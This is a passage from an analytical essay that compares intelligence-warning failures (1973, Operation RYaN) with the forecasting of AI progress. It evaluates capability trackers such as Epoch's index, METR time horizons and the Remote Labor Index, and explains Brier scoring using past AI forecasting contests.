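*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between success and failure, and parts of the 1973 case fit that. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought war unlikely after Hussein's visit but still began reinforcing the Golan Heights, eventually doubling the number of tanks there. In Brookings's view, this saved the Israeli position on that front. The few hours' notice on the last morning allowed Meir to order a full mobilisation.

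The commission worked backwards from a disaster, so hindsight may have made its explanation too neat. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* notes that the idea of a fatal conception came from the commission itself. Penney's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* reports that American agencies also judged that there would be no attack, even though their analysts had considered that Sadat might start a war he expected to lose. This shared misjudgment could mean the evidence was more ambiguous than it looks now. But James Schlesinger, then US defence secretary, recalled that the Americans had assumed the Israelis knew best, so the American judgment was hardly independent.

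The commission wanted several agencies to write their own assessments in future, but this helps only if the agencies are willing to disagree with each other. When Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, military intelligence was reluctant to contradict the Mossad about Israel's Lebanese allies, and some of those allies massacred Palestinian civilians.

### Operation RYaN

Israeli analysts had explained away strong signs because a different one was missing. The Soviet Union made almost the opposite mistake in the early 1980s, when its intelligence officers collected weak signs and passed them on as if they were strong. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for evidence of such preparations. The search was called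 RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Much of what outsiders know about the daily work comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Under a February 1983 directive, the London office was to watch for signs such as late-night lights and unusual numbers of cars at government buildings, extra activity at blood donation centres, and the mass slaughter of cattle. The directive also suggested monitoring the price paid for blood, although British donors are unpaid.

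The list had some logic, since a government preparing for nuclear war might well need blood, preserved meat and long hours from its officials. But officials also work late over budgets, and health services run donation campaigns every year. Late lights in a ministry are therefore very weak evidence of war preparations, and a single ordinary cause, such as a parliamentary crisis, could produce several of the signs at once.

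The incentives made this worse. Gordievsky recalled that most of his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for signs of one, and an officer who reported none looked lazy or incompetent, so they sent alarming reports they didn't believe. Moscow took these as support for its fears and asked for more. Offices in many countries were working from similar instructions, so their reports could look like independent confirmation even though they all drew on Moscow's own list. Grabo calls a similar trap false confirmation, in which apparently separate sources have the same origin.

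The KGB also had a computer model, described in a 1990 American review. It used some 40,000 pieces of data to score Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered 60 the lowest safe score, and by 1984 the model put the Soviet Union at about 45. The score depended on how officials in Moscow had chosen to weight the data, though the amount of data may have made it look objective.

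In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Moscow sent its offices abroad urgent messages about an alert at American bases. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

Israeli analysts needed a regular prompt to ask whether Sadat still thought he needed the bombers. The KGB would have benefited from counting how often each sign had appeared in years when nobody attacked. It also needed to accept reports of no signs as readily as reports that listed some.

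### Tests of structured techniques

American agencies adopted more formal methods after they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. These *structured analytic techniques* include indicator lists, checks of key assumptions, and *analysis of competing hypotheses*. In the last of these, an analyst lists several explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. It seems well suited to a case like 1973, because analysts would have had to judge how well both "exercise" and "war" fitted the Soviet evacuation.

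*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, examined 63 intelligence documents to see how often the agencies used these techniques. Of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 6 clearly used one. So did 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and 4 of 14 from the National Intelligence Council, though two of the council's papers did so only in a box or appendix. Only 3 of the 63 documents included a set of indicators.

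The papers that used techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. The reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right, and neither did the agencies in their own quality reviews. Considering more outcomes probably helps analysts prepare for surprises, but it doesn't show that they give those outcomes sensible probabilities.

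Artner and colleagues found only a few earlier trials. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions worse. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made groups more confident in what they already believed.

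A 2004 experiment by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, tested a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. Participants worked through 60 items of evidence about three possible explanations. It reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants who had never worked in intelligence.

Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and their colleagues later ran a stricter test with 50 intelligence analysts, randomly choosing which of them would be trained in the technique and use it. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, given figures on how common various traits were in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from these figures. The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who worked in their own way. Many of the trained analysts skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it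 reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

One likely reason is that the technique discards information. Suppose a trait occurs in 90% of one tribe and 30% of another. Finding the trait is "consistent" with both tribes, so it may get the same mark in both columns, even though it favours the first by three to one. A forecaster who writes down the two percentages keeps that information.

Simple arithmetic helped the 50 analysts much more. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The test involved brief training and an artificial puzzle. The technique might do better when a team works on a real problem for weeks, but nobody seems to have shown that it does.

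### Scoring warnings against events

From about 2012 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, ran the Open Source Indicators programme, which paid research teams to forecast events such as protests and disease outbreaks from public information, and paid MITRE to check the forecasts. A team led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS, which in November 2012 began sending warnings of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. It combined news, blogs, tweets, exchange rates, food prices and other data, and issued dozens of warnings a day.

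Each warning carried a time stamp and gave the expected date and place of a protest, the protesters' grievance, the group that would protest, and a probability. MITRE's analysts read newspapers from each country and recorded the protests, without using the forecasts. Scorers paired warnings with events. A warning could match only one event, and its predicted date had to be within a few days of the actual date. Matched warnings earned up to four points, one each for getting the date, place, grievance and group right.

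Two measures summarise how often such a system is right and how much it misses:

precision = warnings that matched an event ÷ all warnings

recall = events that matched a warning ÷ all recorded events

If a system issues 100 warnings, 80 of them match protests that newspapers report, and newspapers report 200 protests in all, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. It could raise its recall by warning of a protest in every city every day, but most of those warnings would be false. A system that warned only of strikes unions had already announced would have high precision but miss nearly everything else. Lead time was the time between the delivery of a warning and the first newspaper report of the event.

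In the first year, EMBERS's developers reported a precision of 59%, a recall of 80% and an average lead time of almost four days. By the third year, precision had risen to 87% and lead time to nearly ten days, while recall was 79%. The system beat IARPA's third-year targets for precision (80%) and lead time (seven days) and narrowly missed the target for recall (80%).

Many of these protests were easy to foresee, because organisers advertise marches and some cities have protests every week. The developers therefore compared EMBERS with a simple method that assumed protests would continue at their recent rate, and EMBERS did better. The scores also depended on newspapers, which leave out most small protests, as police records from Madison showed. A correct warning of a protest that no paper covered would have counted as a false alarm.

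### What a person following AI can borrow

Much of this procedure would work for AI on a small scale. A forecaster who writes down her expectations on the first of each month could send the list to a friend. Without looking at it, the friend would record what happened that month from five agreed sources. At the end of the month, they would match the two lists using a rule written beforehand. Few people who follow AI know their recall, because nobody keeps a list of the important events they failed to predict. A news diary with a fixed inclusion rule could provide that list.

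The main difficulty is that the AI events people care about most are rare, whereas EMBERS had thousands of protests to learn from and be scored on. If a forecaster warned of 4 out of 5 major AI events, her recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to over 99%. If she warned of 160 out of 200, the interval would be about 74% to 85%. Scoring her on smaller, more common events, such as new models and benchmark records, would at least show whether she is careless or overconfident. It would provide much less evidence about whether she can foresee the automation of AI research, which has not happened before.

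Secrecy also makes lead time harder to measure. Newspapers usually report a protest within a day or so, so lead time is about the same whether it is measured to the event or to the report. Unlike an army planning a surprise attack, AI companies publish a great deal and advertise their successes, but they can also use a model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. A forecast made two weeks before the announcement may still come several months after the event. If a company later reveals when it first had the result, the forecaster should record that date as well as the date of the announcement.

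The KGB's mistake is easy to repeat with AI. An analyst might treat a few sudden resignations at a laboratory, or an executive's cryptic post, as signs of a secret breakthrough. Before adding such events to a warning list, the analyst should count how often they occurred in the previous two years without a breakthrough following.

The AI version of the 1973 mistake would be a rule such as "AI can't automate research until it has flexible long-term memory". That may be a good hypothesis, and some of the experts Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed might have agreed with it. But anyone who holds it should write down what would count as flexible memory and give the rule a probability below 100%. If AI systems do more and more research without such memory, that person should doubt the rule before looking for reasons the research doesn't count.

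## Using existing AI trackers as sources of indicators

A forecaster who had to write her own test for every signpost, recruit judges and pay for the computing would probably finish with one signpost. Several organisations already publish measurements of AI, and neither side of an argument controls them. But the best-known charts are not always the best evidence. Five questions help in choosing among them:

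1. Did someone choose the measure before seeing the results?
2. Who chooses the tasks?
3. Do the publishers report every model and every failure?
4. What does one unit of the score mean?
5. What result would count against the story people tell with it?

The last question matters because a tracker can be accurate and still show only what every view predicts, as a new benchmark record does.

### Benchmarks in company announcements

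Most readers see the scores that companies publish when they release a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found scores for 231 different benchmarks in 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 school mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were new that year, so some may not have had time to spread.

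Companies also changed what they said a test measured. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Some developers listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Companies also kept citing tests after errors in them were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after that report.

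Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases, so companies may test their models more evenly than they advertise. But a company can choose what to put in an announcement after seeing the scores, so a forecaster can't rely on the same test appearing next year.

### Contamination and training for the test

A score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure. One cause is *contamination*, where the model's training data included the test's questions or answers. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in which GPT-4 correctly filled in missing answer options 57% of the time. This suggests that many of the questions were in its training data.

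Developers can also optimise for a test without seeing its questions. If they know the format, they can train a model on thousands of similar problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The version Meta released to the public was substantially different.

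New questions help distinguish contamination from other problems with a test. If a model does well on the old questions but badly on new ones of the same kind, contamination is the likely reason. If it does well on both but fails at the work the test is meant to measure, the developer may have trained it for the test's format, or the test may never have measured that work. Keeping a test private protects against contamination, but developers can still train models on similar problems.

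It also matters who has seen the questions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a score for its o3 model. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, though access alone doesn't prove that it did.

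### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests soon become too easy, so Epoch AI combines 41 of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 would score 27%, one at 165 would score 73%, and one at 174 would score 94%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. An old model that took only an easy test can be compared with a new one that took only a hard test if a third model took both.

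The scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5 was on the trend when it came out in August 2025, the trend would have reached 167 or 168 by November 2026, which would put Fable 5.2 five or six months ahead. One model above the trend doesn't show that the trend has become steeper, because companies release their improvements in jumps.

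Epoch chooses the tests and keeps adding new ones, so it can't fix the whole measure in advance. It reduces cherry-picking by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. It also uses scores from developers, and acknowledges that the index will overrate a model whose developer has optimised for the tests.

Critics object most to the unit. According to Epoch, a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the formula, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73% on every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well, and would stretch some gaps between models and shrink others. IQ tests have the same weakness, since nobody has shown that the difference in intelligence between 90 and 100 is the same as between 140 and 150. With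 a different curve, the ranking of the models would mostly stay the same, but a claim that progress has sped up might no longer hold. The choice of tests may also explain some of the acceleration since 2024, because many new mathematics and coding tests appeared that year, just as companies began to release models trained to reason at length.

Epoch answers that single values mean nothing, but that comparisons between models and changes in the slope are meaningful. The objection is about the slope, so this doesn't answer it. A better defence is that a signpost doesn't need equal units. Two people who give different probabilities to a score of 195 by a certain date can learn from the result without agreeing on what a point represents.

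They should be careful about what they conclude from it, though. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's trial of six models on tasks from its own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but when Epoch graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The tasks came from one small organisation, and the gap might be smaller or reversed elsewhere. Still, it is a large difference for an index to miss, and Epoch had no obvious reason to make its own index look less useful.

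### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI in a unit that everyone understands, the time a task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that amounts to

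chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task time / horizon)^slope)

The horizon is the task time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, a system should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. Systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person would. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

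The estimates have become less precise as the systems have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for just 5 of those. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, which METR could not have checked reliably with that collection.

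A time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and curve. METR (2026) published one researcher's estimate that the mix of tasks alone can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which flatten it and tend to lengthen the 50% horizon. A system can therefore appear more capable because it failed a trivial task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

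### Are METR's tasks too tidy?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, few of them penalise a single mistake, and nothing in them changes unless the AI system changes it. METR itself lists these as differences from real work. In its original data, from early 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the largest group have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

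He also criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR had about three successful attempts per task in that group, from engineers it recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, though it also offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these recruits. If a specialist needs only one hour for a "five-hour" task, a five-hour horizon greatly exaggerates how close AI is to replacing that specialist.

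METR replies that the trend matters more than the level. If every human time were ten times too long, correcting them would divide every horizon by ten but leave the doubling time unchanged. Any given horizon would arrive 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, although Witkin had expected that uncertainty to be enormous.

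Witkin answers that the errors may vary with task length. If specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true growth is slower than METR's estimate. But METR may instead have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and growth too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

A reader of Witkin's article suggested that critics should write down how far they expect the trend to fail in other fields, and pointed out that METR had already looked at other fields in July 2025. METR found similar exponential trends with very different time horizons, which is evidence against the growth being peculiar to software. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised the measure by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.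 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

So the growth looks real, but Witkin is right that the hours don't carry over to ordinary jobs. Extrapolating them is riskier still. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, Fable 5.2, which scores 24 points above GPT-5's 150, would be 4.8 doublings ahead, with a horizon of about 64 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of this kind with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times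 as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting index points to hours, and some from the messiness of real work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses less tidy tasks. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, the best agent managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

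Mazeika and colleagues chose the measure when agents failed at nearly everything, so they can't be accused of picking it to make AI look good. The measure is also easy to interpret, because one point is one more project in every hundred. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which weakens the argument that fast progress is confined to tasks a computer can grade. However, freelance projects come with a brief, while Epoch's staff often have to work out for themselves which findings matter, and the models did worse at that.

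A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could take 41.3% of freelance work or of freelancers' pay, because projects differ in size and clients may want someone they can talk to. Because the scale ends at 100%, the score can't rise sixteenfold again, and a slower rise near the top wouldn't show that AI progress was slowing. But the score could easily stay near 40% through 2027, which would count against the view that AI will soon do most remote work.

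### RAND's tables of signals and indicators

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND includes two tables of things to watch. One rates the robustness of six signals. Growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates are rated "high". Scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing and data, are rated "medium". Predictions of specific dates and forecasts of economic effects are rated "low".

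Specific dates rate poorly partly because they depend heavily on what the question asks and how it is worded. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts. A robust signal may also fail to distinguish between competing views. For example, more spending on computing power fits nearly every view, though a sharp fall would favour the view that progress is about to stall. The "high" rating for shifting forecasts is generous because, as Sarma and colleagues themselves point out, forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so many of them could be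 wrong in the same way.

Their other table connects five kinds of indicator to the disagreements they bear on:

| What to watch | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests designed to resist memorisation | Whether current methods are enough |
| The share of AI research that AI systems do | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI | How soon the economy will change |
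| The cost of training, and whether models still improve as it rises | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Tests of skills relevant to national security | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

Sarma and colleagues left thresholds and dates out of the table because they think thresholds are hard to set in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances. They warn against treating the indicators as "trip wires". But elsewhere they suggest that people should rethink long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

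Outsiders would have trouble judging that, since the best data are inside the companies. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but the published version was heavily redacted. Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

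### Which trackers can supply a signpost

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to being usable as an indicator without changes. A forecaster could write: "By 31 December 2027, an AI system scores at least 75% on the Remote Labor Index." If someone who expects rapid automation gives this a 60% chance and someone who doesn't gives it 25%, a system reaching that score would favour the first person's view by 2.4 to 1. They still have to agree on what happens if the projects in the index change and on whose results count, since developers choose which models and settings to publish results for.

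The Epoch index can also supply an indicator. At 14 points a year, the record score would reach about 184 by the end of 2027 on the old trend line, or 190 counting from Fable 5.2, so a threshold of 195 would test whether progress is speeding up. But Epoch recalculates old scores when new results come in, and it may change the reference points that set the scale. The forecaster can guard against a change of scale by writing the threshold as a ratio. A score of 195 is 45 points above GPT-5, which is 2.25 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That ratio stays the same if Epoch changes only the scale.

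METR's time horizon takes more work to turn into an indicator. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed wanted to see AI complete 40-hour tasks, which, on his assumptions, would happen around April or May 2027. An enthusiast could claim it had already happened, because 40 hours was inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, while a sceptic could wait until the whole interval was above 40 hours. A usable indicator would specify the edition of the task collection, require the lower end of the interval to pass 40 hours, and include a rule for when METR hasn't tested the leading model. METR skips some models, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

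Epoch's trial on its own work would make a good signpost if Epoch repeated it with the same standard and comparable tasks. The obvious threshold is a model meeting the employee standard for the first time on any of the tasks. A forecaster could use RAND's tables and the benchmarks in company announcements only as sources of subjects for signposts, and would have to supply the test herself.

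## Scoring registered forecasts against events

When a signpost's date arrives, a judge can say only whether the event happened. The forecaster gave a probability, so somebody still has to decide how much credit a 70% deserves. Many forecasting tournaments use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

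Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters who answered the same three questions.

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ana's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 75% on a set test | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 67% | 0.11 |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 67% | 0.11 |
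| A novel written by AI wins a named prize | No | 30% | 0.09 | 67% | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 0.087 | | 0.222 |

Two of the three events happened, so Ben's 67% was right on average. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. But Ben gave every event the same number, so his forecasts didn't help anyone tell which two would happen. Ana's numbers averaged 60%, which was slightly too low, but she gave the lowest number to the prize-winning novel, the one event that didn't happen, and her score is less than half of his. Measuring anyone's calibration takes dozens of questions, far more than the three here.

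Other forecasters have the opposite fault. Suppose Clara says 95% for events that happen three times in four, and 5% for events that happen one time in four. She separates likely events from unlikely ones well, but her average score is about 0.23, hardly better than if she had answered 50% every time. With forecasts of 75% and 25%, she would have scored 0.19. Clara can correct her overconfidence by moving her numbers towards 50%, but adjusting Ben's numbers arithmetically wouldn't improve his forecasts.

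Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 90%. Scores mean little unless people answered the same questions, because anyone can get close to zero by forecasting that unlikely things won't happen.

### Early forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. The best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was then about 7%, and the forecasters expected roughly 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%, a level they had expected around 2025. They were also too low on the MMLU exam (57% forecast, 68% actual), close on recognising actions in videos (73%,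 75%), and slightly too high on recognising images altered to fool the model (70%, 67%). Google published the model behind the MATH result in the last days of June, so a deadline one week earlier would have excluded that result, the forecasters' largest error.

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

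| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more than the specialists. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. Better language models contributed to all four, so the real ratio is much smaller.

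Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air each year by 2024. The median forecast was 600,000 tonnes among the specialists and 320,000 among the superforecasters, while the actual figure was about 10,000. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

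Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

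### Christiano and Yudkowsky on olympiad gold

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would progress. In late 2021 they looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests could win gold at that contest, and a 4% chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

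Christiano also calculated in advance how much each outcome should change a reader's trust in him and Yudkowsky. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should, after a gold, trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If nobody won gold, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's would grow by only about 10%, since 92% divided by 84% is roughly 1.1. He added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and that readers might reasonably change their minds by less. He expected that a gold medal might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would also double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3.

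Shortly before the result, he tightened the terms. On the page of the public betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he promised to concede if there was a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems fully correctly to earn gold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system and generate many candidates, but it had to submit one, with no partial credit.

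That month Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano's forecast got a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's got 0.71, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The market on the question had fallen from about 50% to 26% in the week before the announcement, because no company had said it was trying, and then jumped to 93%. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei recalls that he too thought gold in 2025 "really unlikely" when he joined OpenAI.

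The 2025 IMO was a noisy test of what the two men disagreed about. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than those AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed gold. Readers of Christiano's post had raised this concern in 2022. One, who had helped to judge a similar contest, pointed out that a program could have earned most of the marks in 2015 without any of the ability that the hardest problem required. Christiano's 4% forecast was aimed at that ability, and the hardest problem of 2025 did go unsolved.

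After the announcement, another reader admitted they had lost track of which underlying views had led to the disagreement. The two men had registered their probabilities carefully but written much less about why an olympiad medal should distinguish gradual from abrupt progress.

### A survey that was close on benchmarks

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the results.

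| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Predicted rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
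| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 7 to 9 |

The benchmark forecasts are much better than those of 2021 and 2022, but this doesn't show that forecasters have learned. AI Digest found most of its participants through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, whereas the tournament's superforecasters were far more sceptical. OpenAI also announced o3 while the survey was running, with scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who answered after that had already seen part of the year's progress.

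Some of the written reasons were poor even where the median forecast was good. A few people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible score. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish.

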